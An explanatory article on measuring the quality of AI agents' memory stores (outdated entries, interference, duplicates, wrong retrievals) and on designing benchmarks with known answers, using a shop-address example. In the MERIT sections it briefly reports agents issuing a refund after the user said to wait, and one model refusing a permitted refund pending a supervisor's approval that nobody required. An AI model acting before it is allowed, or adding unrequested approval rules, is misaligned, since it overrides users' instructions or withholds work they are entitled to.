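# Measuring the quality of an AI agent's memory: out-of-date entries, interference, redundancy and wrong retrievals

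## How an agent's memory works and how it goes wrong

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps, calls tools and acts on a user's behalf. Many agents keep a memory store, a set of records outside the model that carries over between sessions. A web shop's agent might record that a customer prefers email to phone calls. A coding agent might record that a certain fix crashed the build last Friday. Measuring the quality of such a memory means checking whether the records are still true, whether they repeat or crowd out one another, whether the agent finds the right one when it needs it, and whether it acts on that record.

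### Why an agent needs a store

Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as large language models (LLMs) "autonomously using tools in a loop". On each turn of the loop, the model receives text, called the context, and produces more text, which may include a request to run a tool such as a database query or a label printer. The surrounding software runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again.

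Training sets a model's parameters, and conversations normally don't change them. The model can seem to remember within a session because the software sends the earlier turns with every new call. Once the session ends, the model no longer receives that text. In November 2025, VentureBeat quoted Anthropic's engineers as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before." *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of the field by Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), calls this property statelessness and defines agent memory as an external repository that connects the model's frozen knowledge to a changing environment.

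The context window, the largest amount of text a model can take in at once, sets a hard limit on how much of its history an agent can send, and recall gets worse well before that limit. Anthropic calls this "context rot" and says that every model, to some degree, recalls what is in the window less accurately as it fills. This is partly because the model relates each token (a word or piece of a word) to every other, so *n* tokens make *n*² pairs to keep track of. An agent working for a shop with years of correspondence therefore has to pick out the few lines that matter for today's order.

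Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, another survey, writes the arrangement as two equations:

*a*ₜ = π(*x*ₜ, R(*M*ₜ, *x*ₜ), *g*ₜ)

*M*ₜ₊₁ = U(*M*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *r*ₜ)

In the first, the model π chooses an action *a* from the current input *x*, its goals *g* and whatever the reading function R retrieves from the memory *M*. In the second, the function U updates the memory from the input, the action, the feedback *o* and any reward signal *r*. What the agent writes affects its later actions, which in turn affect what it writes next, so one bad write can do damage for many steps.

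### One address from message to label

Suppose a customer, Hanna Lind, buys from a shop with such an agent. In March she gives her delivery address as 14 Mill Lane. In September she writes that she has moved and that parcels should go to 9 Station Road. In November she orders a lamp, and the agent has to print a label. Her brother Jonas, also a customer, still lives at 14 Mill Lane.

Memory can fail at three stages here: write, retrieve and use.

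*Write* means saving an entry, which is one record in the store. Somebody has to decide how much text an entry holds. Single sentences allow precise lookups, but Du warns that they can break up a train of events into meaningless pieces. "I've moved", for example, is nearly useless without Hanna's name attached. Whole conversations keep the context but make the useful line harder to find. An append-only store adds Hanna's new address beside the March entry and never revises or deletes anything. An update-on-write store replaces the old address with the new one.

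*Retrieve* means finding the entry again. Usually, a separate, smaller model turns each entry into a long list of numbers, called its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When the agent needs something, the software embeds the query too and compares it with every entry, or uses a faster approximate search if the store is large. A common similarity score treats the query's embedding **q** and the entry's embedding **e** as arrows in space and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is the dot product **q**·**e** divided by the product of their lengths. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls as they diverge. Top-k retrieval then returns the k entries with the highest scores.

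Suppose the agent searches for "delivery address of Hanna Lind" and gets the following scores. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic.

| Entry | Written | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hanna Lind's delivery address is 14 Mill Lane. | March | 0.91 |
| Deliveries for Hanna Lind go to 14 Mill Lane. | May | 0.89 |
| Jonas Lind's delivery address is 14 Mill Lane. | June | 0.86 |
| Hanna has moved, send parcels to 9 Station Road. | September | 0.78 |
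| Hanna Lind prefers email to phone calls. | April | 0.55 |

With k = 3, the search does not retrieve the Station Road entry. With k = 4 it does, along with three entries that point to Mill Lane, so the larger k only shifts the difficulty of choosing between them from the search to the model. The search score measures similarity in meaning, not whether an entry is true. Luo and colleagues note that outdated knowledge in general fails without warning and can still rank as highly relevant in a search by meaning.

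Designers can reduce this problem by adding keyword search, filtering by customer or date, having the model reword the query, or giving recent entries extra weight. Favoring recent entries would help Hanna, but it would probably hurt a patient whose allergy was recorded three years ago and has not changed since.

*Use* is the step from reading an entry to acting on it. The software places the retrieved entries in the context with the order and the shop's instructions. The model then writes the call to the label printer, and it may copy the address from the wrong entry.

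### Four designs

**Raw passages with retrieval.** The simplest store keeps past conversations unchanged and searches them. In September 2025, the software developer Simon Willison wrote on his weblog that Claude's chat memory worked this way. He described two tools, one that searched the user's past chats and one that fetched recent ones, with no written summaries in between. Nothing is lost or garbled when a conversation is stored this way, but Hanna's March message stays in the store permanently and is as easy to find as the September one.

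An agent's memory can be **a summary that the model rewrites**, periodically condensing the history into a shorter text and carrying that forward. Anthropic's guide describes a version for single long tasks, called compaction, in which a summary replaces a conversation that is nearing the context window's limit. The main weakness is that each pass drops rare details, which Du calls summarization drift. Du gives the example of an agent with 50 interactions a day, whose first week of 350 turns has been summarized at least three times. An instruction from day one never to call the production database directly may survive the first summary but be missing after the third. Hanna's new address, mentioned once in September, could be lost in the same way.

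A **fact store that updates on write** has a slot for each fact, such as the address field in Hanna's database row, and a new value overwrites the old one. Lookup by customer number is exact and needs no similarity score. But someone has to design the slots in advance, and the software has to work out that "I've moved" refers to this customer's address field. If it picks Jonas's row by mistake, it overwrites his correct address and leaves Hanna's outdated one in place. Unless the store keeps a change log, an update also erases the old address, so the agent can't look it up when Hanna asks where her March parcel went.

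**Notes that the agent manages itself.** The agent decides what to store in a folder it is given. In the system described in Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation, Claude can create, read, edit, rename and delete files that persist between sessions, and has a standing instruction to check the folder before doing anything else. One sample command replaces the line "Favorite color: blue" with "Favorite color: green". The command edits one file and must match the old text exactly. If that text occurs twice in the file, the documentation recommends returning an error that lists the lines. A copy in another file stays unchanged unless the agent finds it and edits it too, so the upkeep of the store depends on how careful the model is.

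Production systems mostly mix these designs, according to Du, so one agent can have the weaknesses of several at once.

### Five faults, one wrong label

Developers know that memory stores deteriorate over time. *Dreams*, Anthropic's documentation for a clean-up feature still in research preview, explains that agents' writes are "local and incremental" and that over many sessions a store "accumulates duplicates, contradictions, and stale entries." The clean-up job reads the store and up to 100 past session transcripts, then produces a new store, merging duplicates and replacing outdated entries with the latest value.

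The table above shows several faults tangled together. Each of them can send Hanna's lamp to 14 Mill Lane without help from the others.

A **stale entry** was true when the agent wrote it but is no longer true. If the agent never saved the September message, the store holds the March address and nothing newer. The search returns the best entry available and the model uses it correctly, but the lamp still goes to Mill Lane. A *superseded value* is an earlier value of a fact that has since been given a new one. Mill Lane is a superseded value of Hanna's address, but an entry reading "in March, Hanna lived at 14 Mill Lane" is not stale, because it remains true. If Hanna had moved without telling the shop, her entry would be stale even though the store held no newer value, and tidying the store could not reveal the problem.

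A **rival entry** is similar enough to the right one for the agent to retrieve or use it instead. Suppose the store has Hanna's new address and not her old one, but also has her brother Jonas's. A search for "Lind, delivery address" returns both entries, and the agent uses Jonas's. There is nothing wrong with the rival entry itself, since Jonas does live at Mill Lane. The risk depends partly on how the shop divides up its records. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes both stores for single users and stores that many agents share, and another customer's address can get in the way only in a shared store.

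A **duplicate** repeats what another entry already records. Three copies of the old address can fill the results of a top-3 search and push the new address to fourth. The agent might also correct one copy in September, miss the other two, and retrieve one of those in November. *Redundancy* is the share of a store, or of a retrieved set, that repeats other entries. Duplicates of a true entry do less harm, but they still take up places that other entries could have filled.

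A **wrong retrieval** happens when the store holds the right entry but the search returns a different one. This can happen even when every entry is accurate. The store might contain the September message, which is the right entry, and a log line from spring, "Delivered to Hanna Lind, delivery address 14 Mill Lane, 12 March". The log line shares more words with the query, so a top-1 search returns it, and the agent takes the address from a past delivery as the current one.

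Finally, the agent can **retrieve the right entry but not act on it**. The context contains the correct address, Station Road, but also an order history from another tool that shows Mill Lane on every past parcel. The model copies Mill Lane from the order history.

These five faults are of two kinds. Stale, rival and duplicate entries are conditions of the store, and they can remain there for months without causing harm. A wrong retrieval or an ignored entry is an event in one particular lookup, often caused by a condition of the store. The two kinds also need different remedies. Fixing how the agent saves changes doesn't help when the model has the right address in its context but doesn't use it. All five faults put 14 Mill Lane on the label, so nobody can tell from the label which one occurred.

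### Where the word interference comes from

Psychologists call competition between similar memories interference. *Interference theory*, MacLeod's handbook chapter on the history of the idea, traces the first experiments to John Bergström, who wrote of the "interference of associations" in 1893. Bergström had people sort a deck of 80 cards into piles by the word or picture on each card, then sort the reshuffled deck with the piles in new places. The second sort took much longer, and people kept putting cards where the old piles had been. The slowdown almost disappeared when the second deck had different words or pictures, which ruled out fatigue as the cause.

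Psychologists distinguish *proactive interference*, in which older information disrupts the recall of newer information, as in Bergström's sorting task, from *retroactive interference*, in which newer information disrupts the recall of older information. Georg Müller and Alfons Pilzecker described the retroactive form in 1900 as "retroactive inhibition", and it dominated research for half a century, perhaps because it is more intuitive. Charles Osgood was the first to use both modern terms, in 1946.

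Work on agent memory often refers back to a 1957 paper in *Psychological Review*, which Benton Underwood opens by treating interference as beyond serious dispute. He put the emphasis on proactive interference, in which earlier learning makes later material harder to recall. He compared studies that tested people on a list 24 hours after they learned it, and found that the more lists they had learned beforehand, the worse they recalled it. He concluded that older experiments had overstated the normal rate of forgetting, perhaps threefold, because their subjects had nearly always learned other lists first.

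Like Hanna's change of address, the classic laboratory test of interference keeps the cue and changes the response. *Test delay and change awareness moderate retroactive and proactive memory effects* (2026) describes how people learn one list with pairs such as "knee, bone" and later another with changed pairs such as "knee, bend". Control pairs use a new cue each time, and interference shows up as poorer recall for the changed pairs than for the controls, or as answers from the wrong list. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) tested language models for the proactive version. One of their examples is a patient's blood pressure, which is 120 at triage, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge. The model has to give the latest reading, and the error of interest is giving an earlier one even though the latest is also in the context.

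Interference occurs when an agent loses access to the right entry because similar entries compete with it. They can compete during the search, for one of the k places, or in the context, when it contains several addresses at once. In proactive interference, an older entry gets in the way of a newer one, as Mill Lane does with Station Road in November. Retroactive interference works in the other direction, as when Hanna asks where her March parcel went and the agent answers Station Road. Jonas's entry can cause either kind, depending on whether the agent saved it before or after Hanna's.

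Forgetting is easier to study in agents than in people because researchers can inspect an agent's memory store. Psychologists have struggled to separate interference from decay, since nobody can keep a person's mind empty between learning and test. With an agent, researchers can check whether an update has overwritten an entry, which is deletion, or whether the entry is still there but the agent can't retrieve it, which may be interference.

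## Why task success does not show the state of the memory

Most people who test agents never inspect the memory store. They give the agent tasks or questions and report its success rate, the share it gets right. But an agent can succeed with a bad memory or fail with a good one.

### Right results from a bad memory

Suppose the memory of a shop's agent contains only Hanna Lind's old address, 14 Mill Lane. In December she buys a gift card, which the agent sends by email. In January she buys a rug and types her new address into the order form herself. The agent's success rate on her orders is 100% despite the stale entry, because neither order depended on it and a success rate reflects only the entries that the tasks happened to need.

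Measured results show the same gap. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested six memory systems on simulated conversations between a chatbot and 20 invented users. Mem0, one of the six, made 25.5% of the required updates correctly but answered 53% of the questions correctly. In a longer version of the test, which padded each user's history to a million tokens with irrelevant chat, Mem0 saved 3% of the facts it should have saved but still answered 28% of the questions correctly.

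Part of that last gap probably comes from which facts the questions ask about. When Chen and colleagues weighted the facts by importance and gave half credit for partial matches, Mem0's score rose from 3% to 12%. Lucky guesses and questions whose right answer is "I don't know" may account for some of the rest. Some memory tests include such questions, and an agent with an empty store can get them right every time.

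### Wrong results from a good memory

*Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced MemoryArena, a set of 701 tasks. Each task is a chain of subtasks, about seven on average. Each subtask has its own session, so the agent has to carry what it learns from one session to the next.

The success rate does not distinguish memory failures from other failures. In one shopping run, the agent had to buy a gel cream, preferably the cheapest suitable one. It bought the first product listed, for $19.99, without looking at the others. The right one cost $13.45. This mistake had nothing to do with memory. In another run, the memory search failed to return a note that the agent's soundbar was a compact model, and the agent bought an incompatible wall mount.

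The travel tasks show that an agent can fail often even when its memory has lost nothing. The agent plans a group trip one traveler at a time, and later travelers' wishes refer to earlier plans, such as having dinner with Rebecca on the second day. He and colleagues put the whole history into the model's context, so nothing could be lost in storage or retrieval. They then grouped the wishes by how long a chain of earlier decisions each one depended on, counting only cases in which the agent had got those earlier decisions right. The agent met 48% of the wishes with the shortest chains and 15% of those with the longest.

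They also approximated an oracle, a test condition in which a perfect version replaces one stage of the memory. They gave the agent the correct results of all earlier subtasks and short notes on how to do the work. Success rose from 1% to just under 3% in shopping, from 0% to 5% in travel, from 6% to 11% in web search and from 26% to 42% in mathematics. He and colleagues point out that nobody can say exactly what a perfect memory would contain for such tasks, but most of the tasks still failed with a memory about as good as they could make it.

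Changing the model can also change the score while the memory stays the same. With the full history in context, GPT-5.1-mini met 52% of the travel constraints and Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 89%, though the share of groups whose whole trip was right was 0% for both. With a weak model, scores can be too low to distinguish a good memory from a poor one. *Harness the Memory* (2026) reran the travel tasks with the small open model Qwen3-8B, and every kind of memory scored between 2.6% and 4.0%, even with partial credit.

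### From one score to several

LoCoMo and LongMemEval, two influential tests of long-term memory from 2024, give the agent a long record of past conversations and score its answers to questions about them. LoCoMo's conversations have up to 35 sessions, but according to Chen and colleagues it has no explicit updates, so an agent can do well without replacing an entry. LongMemEval includes updates, but its main score is still based on the final answer.

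Chen and colleagues write the process behind such an answer as a set of nested functions:

*ŷ* = A(R(U(E(*D*)), *q*), *q*)

E extracts facts from the dialogue *D*, U updates the store, R retrieves entries for the question *q*, and the model A writes the answer *ŷ*. As with the address on Hanna's label, a wrong *ŷ* doesn't show which of the four functions failed. (The error may also be in the answer key.)

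In 2025 researchers began to replace the single score with several. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MemBench*, measured efficiency and capacity as well as accuracy. Hu, Wang and McAuley (2026), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, introduced a benchmark called MemoryAgentBench, first posted in July 2025. It scores four abilities separately: accurate retrieval, learning during the test, understanding of long histories and selective forgetting. No method mastered all four. One peer reviewer called the forgetting task "boutique" and "somewhat fabricated". Hu and colleagues replied that it is very hard to label exactly what an agent should forget in a natural history of more than 100,000 tokens. They added that the model o4-mini did very well on a 6,000-token version, so the task is at least solvable.

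MemoryAgentBench still infers each ability from answers. HaluMem, which followed in November 2025, looks at the entries themselves. After each session, Chen and colleagues compare what the system saved with a list of labeled facts:

memory recall = facts saved correctly ÷ facts the system should have saved

update accuracy = updates made correctly ÷ updates the system should have made

Chen and colleagues count wrong updates and missed updates separately. Mem0 got under 1% of the required updates wrong but missed 74% of them. They attribute the missed updates mainly to earlier failures to save the facts, since a system can't revise a fact it never saved.

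MemoryArena (He et al., February 2026) went back to measuring final success rate, but on linked tasks. Memory systems with near-perfect scores on LoCoMo averaged between 9% and 20% success on these tasks, depending on the model and the memory. Du's survey reports that agents that do nearly perfectly on LoCoMo score 40–60% on MemoryArena, and that replacing an active memory with a long context cut task completion there from over 80% to about 45%. Neither claim fits MemoryArena's own tables, where GPT-5.1-mini averaged 16% with its full history in context and agents with dedicated memory systems averaged 12–14%.

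A peer reviewer asked for retrieval hit rates and update quality. The MemoryArena team replied that some of the systems, including MIRIX, give no access to their retrieval and update steps. The team also wrote that past information in its tasks stays relevant by design, which makes MemoryArena poorly suited to finding out-of-date entries.

### WorldMemArena and its score for every stage

*WorldMemArena* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did measure those steps, including MIRIX's. It uses an adapter for each system to export what the system has just saved, what its store now contains and what it retrieves for a question.

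WorldMemArena has 461 tasks, averaging 18.4 sessions each, and 24,258 questions. Some tasks, of which the appendix lists only 38, follow an invented person or project whose circumstances change. The other tasks come from records of agents at work in computer interfaces and simulated rooms. An average session has labels for ten facts to remember, three updates and two distractors, such as a joke that the agent shouldn't save. Each question comes with a list of the labeled facts needed to answer it.

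A language model judges whether entries and answers match the labels. According to the appendix, it is the same model that wrote the answers, which is a weakness. Liu and colleagues compute these measures within each task and then average over tasks:

| Stage | Measure | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Write | Memory recall | importance weights of the labeled facts saved ÷ weights of all labeled facts in the session |
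| Write | Correct, hallucinated or irrelevant entries | entries with that verdict ÷ all entries written in the session |
| Write | Interference rejection | distractors rejected ÷ (distractors rejected + distractors saved) |
| Write (updates) | Update handling | (1.0 × updated + 0.5 × both + 0 × outdated) ÷ all updates |
| Retrieve | Retrieval coverage | needed facts found anywhere in the retrieved list ÷ needed facts, averaged over questions |
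| Retrieve | Recall@K | needed facts found in the top K results ÷ needed facts |
| Retrieve | NDCG@K | DCG ÷ the highest possible DCG, where DCG = Σ ρₖ ÷ log₂(k + 1) for ranks k = 1 to K |
| Use | Correct, hallucinated or omitted answers | answers with that verdict ÷ all judged answers |

In the NDCG row, ρₖ is 1 if the result at rank k supplies a needed fact that no higher-ranked result has supplied, and 0 otherwise. NDCG gives a needed fact more weight at rank 1 than at rank 10. "Interference" here means distracting remarks, not competition between similar entries.

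The authors ran ten memory systems, all with the small model GPT-5.4-nano. Four of them show the pattern:

| System | Labeled facts stored | Update handling | Retrieval coverage | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding retriever | 86% | 59% | 73% | 52% |
| MemGPT | 85% | 58% | 85% | 58% |
| AUGUSTUS | 85% | 57% | 57% | 42% |
| A-Mem | 53% | 59% | 74% | 55% |

The embedding retriever stored far more of the labeled facts than A-Mem, which writes its own linked notes, but answered slightly fewer questions correctly. Across all ten systems, correct answers correlated strongly with retrieval coverage (0.87) but hardly at all with facts stored (0.01).

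Liu and colleagues conclude that storing more correct memories doesn't guarantee better performance. The figures support that but don't show that storage is irrelevant. Six of the ten systems stored between 84% and 87% of the facts, so there was little variation in storage that could explain differences in performance. Leaving out just one system, A-Mem, raises the correlation between storage and performance from 0.01 to 0.40.

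A-Mem's retrieved lists covered 74% of the facts that the questions needed, although it had stored only 53% of the labeled facts. A search can't return what isn't in the store, but memory recall is measured over every labeled fact and retrieval coverage only over those that some question needs. A-Mem may have saved the useful facts and skipped many of the others, or the adapter may have missed some of what it saved. Either way, 53% understates how well its store served the questions.

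### How a store that deletes nothing scores 59% on updates

In the main text of *WorldMemArena*, an update succeeds only if the store keeps the new fact and removes or overwrites the old one, so an append-only store should score close to zero. Yet the embedding retriever, which adds material and never revises it, scored 59%, the highest of the ten tested.

The formula in the appendix is more lenient than the rule in the text. It gives half a point whenever the old and new facts are both in the store, so a store that saved every new fact and deleted nothing would score 50%.

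That leaves nine points to explain. Let *u* be the share of updates after which the judge found only the new fact, *b* the share with both facts and *o* the share with only the old one. The three add up to 1, so

score = *u* + *b*/2 = 1/2 + (*u* − *o*)/2

A score of 59% requires *u* to be 18 percentage points larger than *o*. An append-only store can seem to contain only the new fact if the agent never saved the old one or the judge overlooked it. Liu and colleagues don't publish the three shares separately, so readers can't tell which happened.

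The ten systems all scored between 53% and 59%, and very different memories can produce scores around that level. A shop's agent would score 50% if it kept both the old and the new address for every customer who had moved. It would also score 50% if it had only the new address for half of them and only the old address for the other half. In the second case, half of those customers' parcels would go to the wrong house no matter how good the search was.

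### Which quality measures anyone reports

Du's survey proposes a set of measures for memory quality, to go alongside task success, cost and privacy. They are the precision and recall of retrieved records, the contradiction rate, the staleness distribution and the coverage of task-relevant facts. Du gives no formulas for them. HaluMem and WorldMemArena come closest to supplying them:

| Proposed measure | In HaluMem | In WorldMemArena |
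|---|---|---|
| Recall of retrieved records | not reported | retrieval coverage, Recall@K |
| Precision of retrieved records | not reported | not reported |
| Coverage of task-relevant facts | memory recall | memory recall |
| Contradiction rate | part of the wrong-update rate | part of the update score ("both") |
| Staleness distribution | missed-update rate only | part of the update score ("outdated") |

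Researchers report coverage and retrieval recall, but neither team reports precision, the share of retrieved entries that the agent needed. NDCG is no substitute, because adding useless entries below the right one doesn't lower the NDCG score.

Neither team reports a contradiction rate or a staleness distribution for the whole memory store. HaluMem's missed-update rate, which runs from 37% to 94% across the six systems in the shorter version, is the share of changes that a system missed. It doesn't measure what share of the entries are false today or how long they have been false, which a shop owner would want to know. A memory store can miss most of its updates and still be largely accurate if few facts change.

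### Whether stored quality is worth measuring

One objection is that if systems that store more don't answer better, the quality of what they store may matter only to engineers. Hanna wants her lamp and doesn't care what else is in the shop's records. He et al. take a similar view in their replies to reviewers, where they defend testing memory end to end. They argue that information an agent can't retrieve is "effectively unusable", and that retrieval, reasoning and action belong together.

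The objection relies heavily on WorldMemArena, and HaluMem's results are evidence against the objection. Across the five HaluMem systems with figures for both, facts saved and correct answers correlate at 0.98 in the shorter version and 0.99 in the longer one. Five systems is a very small sample, and the best performer, MemOS, is made by MemTensor, which employs some of HaluMem's authors. But these systems saved between 15% and 74% of the facts in the shorter version, a much wider range than in WorldMemArena. When systems differ this widely in how much they save, storage does seem to affect the answers.

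Storage would still matter even if the correlation were zero. Suppose an agent can answer correctly only if it has saved the fact, finds it and uses it properly. In an invented example, one agent saves 90% of the facts, finds 60% of those and properly uses 90% of what it finds, so it answers about 49% of questions correctly. A second agent saves 60%, finds 90% and uses 90%, and gets the same result. The first agent needs a better search, but the second needs to save more, because even a perfect search couldn't take it above 60%.

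The best reason to measure an agent's memory is that a success rate describes tasks the agent has already done, while the memory affects tasks still to come. For example, if one in a thousand of a shop's parcels is for a customer who has moved, an agent could have the wrong address for every such customer and still deliver 99.9% of parcels correctly. If the shop then mailed a catalog to every customer, the catalogs for all those who had moved would go to the wrong addresses, which someone could have prevented by checking the agent's entries beforehand.

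This reply assumes that faults in a store today lead to failures later. That is plausible, but neither HaluMem nor WorldMemArena tests it. A researcher would have to score a number of stores, run the agents for some weeks, and check whether agents with low-scoring stores failed more often. Without such a study, nobody knows how well a given score predicts failures, or which measure would predict them earliest.

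The reply also doesn't justify every measure of quality. Many facts in a store will never matter to any task, and an agent that skips them loses nothing, as A-Mem's results suggest. A better store also won't help much if the agent ignores correct entries or can't do the task, as in most of the MemoryArena runs with near-perfect memory. Evaluations therefore still need task success to check whether the quality scores measure anything useful.

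The shop would also have trouble scoring its memory store, because it has no other record of where its customers really live. Chen and colleagues could score a store because they had generated the users' lives themselves, and Liu and colleagues could because they had labeled every session.

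## Building a test whose right answers are known

Researchers can invent a shop's customers and decide where each one lives and when each one moves. They then take the agent through these events session by session and check its work against the facts they set.

### Writing the history

The first step in building a test with known answers is to plant facts that the agent will need later. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) presents MERIT, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to help simulated users with customer support, IT operations and personal errands. In one session, a user and the agent agree on a fact, such as the amount of a partial refund, and the user tells the agent not to act yet. In a later session, the agent has to make the refund, and nothing it receives in that session repeats the amount.

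Next, the tester schedules changes. The simplest kind replaces a value once. The benchmark in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) adds chains of updates, facts that expire, and values that change and then revert. A change can also be left unstated. In *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user who cycles to work mentions a leg cast months later but doesn't mention cycling.

The test then needs rival entries, such as one for another customer with the same surname. Each rival needs a value that no other entry has. If Hanna's brother still lived at her old address, nobody could tell from the label which of the two entries the agent had used, so in the test he should live elsewhere.

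The history also needs controls, which are facts that never change. Without them, a memory that always kept the latest version of a fact would look perfect. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes some controls harder by adding a later false statement that the memory should not accept.

Finally, the tester places the probes, with unrelated sessions in between. The tester needs to check those sessions, because a remark in one of them could change the right answer. Chao and colleagues padded each history to 50 sessions and used a language model to filter out any chat that contradicted or continued the planted facts. They also checked the dates, because a leg cast worn for six weeks wouldn't affect a commute three months later.

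Here is a small history for the shop:

| Session | What happens | Purpose | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hanna Lind gives her address, 14 Mill Lane | planted fact | |
| 2 | Omar Haddad gives his, 5 Hill Road | control | |
| 3 | Jonas Lind gives his, 22 Quay Street | rival | |
| 4 | A customer asks about lampshades | filler | |
| 5 | Hanna orders a rug | probe | 14 Mill Lane |
| 6 | Hanna writes that she has moved to 9 Station Road | change | |
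| 7 | A customer returns a kettle | filler | |
| 8 | Hanna orders a lamp | probe | 9 Station Road |
| 9 | Omar orders a chair | probe of the control | 5 Hill Road |
| 10 | Hanna asks which address the shop had before she moved | probe | 14 Mill Lane |

In session 8, a label with 14 Mill Lane suggests that the agent used the superseded value, and one with 22 Quay Street suggests that it used the rival. If the label in session 5 was also wrong, the agent had trouble with Hanna's address before it changed. Session 9 detects a memory that overwrites too freely. Session 10 detects one that fails to return the old address, though the answer alone doesn't show whether the store deleted it or the search missed it. The tester should run each probe on a separate copy of the store, because the rug order may otherwise leave a second record of Mill Lane and make session 8 harder.

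The answer key can hold more than one value per probe. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) describes keys that also list the previous value, who introduced it and the order of the changes, which allows partial credit. In *MemShift* (2026), a program computes the key from the simulated world, with no human labeling. If a person has deleted the fact, the right response is to decline to answer. A second program checks that every right value appears in the text given to the agent, and all 274,232 facts in the test worlds passed.

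### Three safeguards

A probe measures memory only if the agent can't get the answer any other way. If the shop's order tool returned Hanna's current address, an agent with no memory at all would print the right label. MERIT's leak check runs while the software generates the tasks. It confirms that the right value appears neither in the text the agent receives for the probe nor in the database at the start. Mishra and Mishra then ran an agent without memory. In the pilot it completed none of the tasks that depended on earlier sessions and 83–100% of those that didn't, so the dependent tasks were not failing because the agent couldn't use its tools. (In later runs on changed facts, the score without memory reached 5% in places.)

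In early runs of MERIT, some agents paid the refund during the planting session, although the user had told them to wait. The refund was then already in the database when the probe came, so the checking program counted a success even if the agent had forgotten the amount. Checking the text could not have caught this leak. Mishra and Mishra therefore require the result to be absent at the start of the probe session and present at the end. Across 9,940 sessions, 22 probes began with the result already present, and all 22 count as failures. This is slightly unfair to the agents, since one that paid too early may have remembered the amount.

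The last safeguard is a fixed random seed, the number from which a program derives its random choices. With the same seed, every memory system faces the same customers, changes and probes, so the tester doesn't mistake an easier set of tasks for a better memory. Results from a single seed can still mislead, because scores can vary widely between seeds. In MERIT's customer-support tasks with changed facts, one memory system scored 45%, 90% and 75% on three seeds. A fixed seed also doesn't make a model fully repeatable. In *MemStrata*, Yadav (2026) resent unchanged requests with the same seed, and 1.5–2.3% of the marks changed.

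### Invented or real histories

An invented history has an exact answer key, but it contains only the kinds of change its designer thought of. Chao and colleagues also acknowledge that conversations written by a model may not resemble real ones. Real revision histories avoid that weakness. *MINTEVAL* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses both invented and real histories. Two of its four collections are generated, one from very short stories and one from simulated chats, and templates turn the known facts into questions. The other two consist of successive versions of Wikipedia articles (99 on average) and code changes in GitHub projects (61 on average). Nobody planned those changes for a test, and they affect one another, as when an edit to one file requires edits to others.

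Using real histories makes the answer key less certain. A language model wrote the questions and answers, and six people, three of whom worked on the study, checked a sample and found 95.6% of the pairs valid. Real histories also weaken the leak check, because the model being tested may have read the Wikipedia article in training. Asking about the version two edits back makes that knowledge less useful. The tester also can't add a rival or delay a change to see what difference it makes.

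The choice of history can affect which memory method scores higher. Dedicated memory systems beat simpler methods by 9.9 points on the short generated stories but trailed them by 3.0 points on the other collections. Length may explain this as well as realism does, since the stories average 300 tokens and the other histories at least 86,000. An invented history is better for finding out which fault an agent has. Real histories are useful afterwards, to check that the finding holds on material the designer didn't invent.

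### Direct questions or tasks

Chao and colleagues test every change in three ways. For the cyclist with the leg cast, one question is whether the user still commutes by bike. Another is a request for a new cycling route, which assumes the old fact is still true. In the last, the user asks for the best way to get to the office tomorrow and mentions neither the bike nor the cast.

A direct question is easy to write and mark, and a wrong answer is fairly clear evidence of a memory failure. But the word "still" in the question hints that something may have changed, and Hanna gives the agent no such hint when she orders a lamp. A task that depends on the fact without mentioning it also tests whether the agent thinks to look for it.

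An agent can fail a task for reasons unrelated to memory, however. In one MERIT run, Claude Opus 4.8 recalled a revised refund correctly but declined to pay it without a supervisor's approval. Mishra and Mishra noticed this because the model succeeded only 75% of the time with the complete history in its context, while the three models in their main comparison never failed under that condition. A tester who uses both kinds of probe on the same entry can tell whether an agent lacks the fact or knows it but doesn't apply it.

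### Scoring by rule or by language model

When the probe is a task, a program can often check the result. MERIT's program, for example, checks the database for the right refund. Free-text answers are harder to check. *ATANT v1.1* (2026) describes a LoCoMo scoring script in Mem0's code that searches some answers for the wording of the key. A long answer can pass because it happens to include that wording, even though a short, correct paraphrase would fail. The script also marks any answer wrong if the key is empty, as it is for 444 of the 446 questions in LoCoMo's unanswerable category. Those keys are empty because the agent should decline to answer, so the script marks the correct response to those questions wrong.

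A faulty rule makes the same mistake every time, which can look like a weakness in the memory. AutoMem, which makes a memory product, thought its system was bad at questions about time until its developers found that their script took the dates from the question instead of the answer. Fixing the script raised the score from 22.2% to 92.06%.

A language model acting as judge can recognize a paraphrase, but its strictness depends on its instructions. *EnSIMem* (2026) prints a LoCoMo prompt that tells the judge to "be generous" and to accept a longer answer if it touches the same topic as the key. In *We audited LoCoMo*, penfieldlabs (2026) tested a judge on deliberately wrong answers. The judge caught about 89% of wrong names and dates but accepted 63% of vague answers that had the right topic but no details. The LongMemEval prompt in *EnSIMem* is a bigger problem for testing out-of-date entries,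 because it has the judge accept an updated answer even when older information is also present. An agent that answered "14 Mill Lane or 9 Station Road" could pass even though only one address is current.

### How far a scorer agrees with people

Researchers check automatic scoring against human marks. Chao and colleagues found that their automatic judge agreed with people on 95.8% of 240 answers. Mishra and Mishra report 93% agreement on 100 items for their value tracer, a program that searches the agent's tool calls for the remembered value to see whether the agent used it. These figures are not comparable, partly because the judge decides whether an answer is right while the tracer looks for a string, but mainly because chance alone would produce different levels of agreement in the two samples.

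Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

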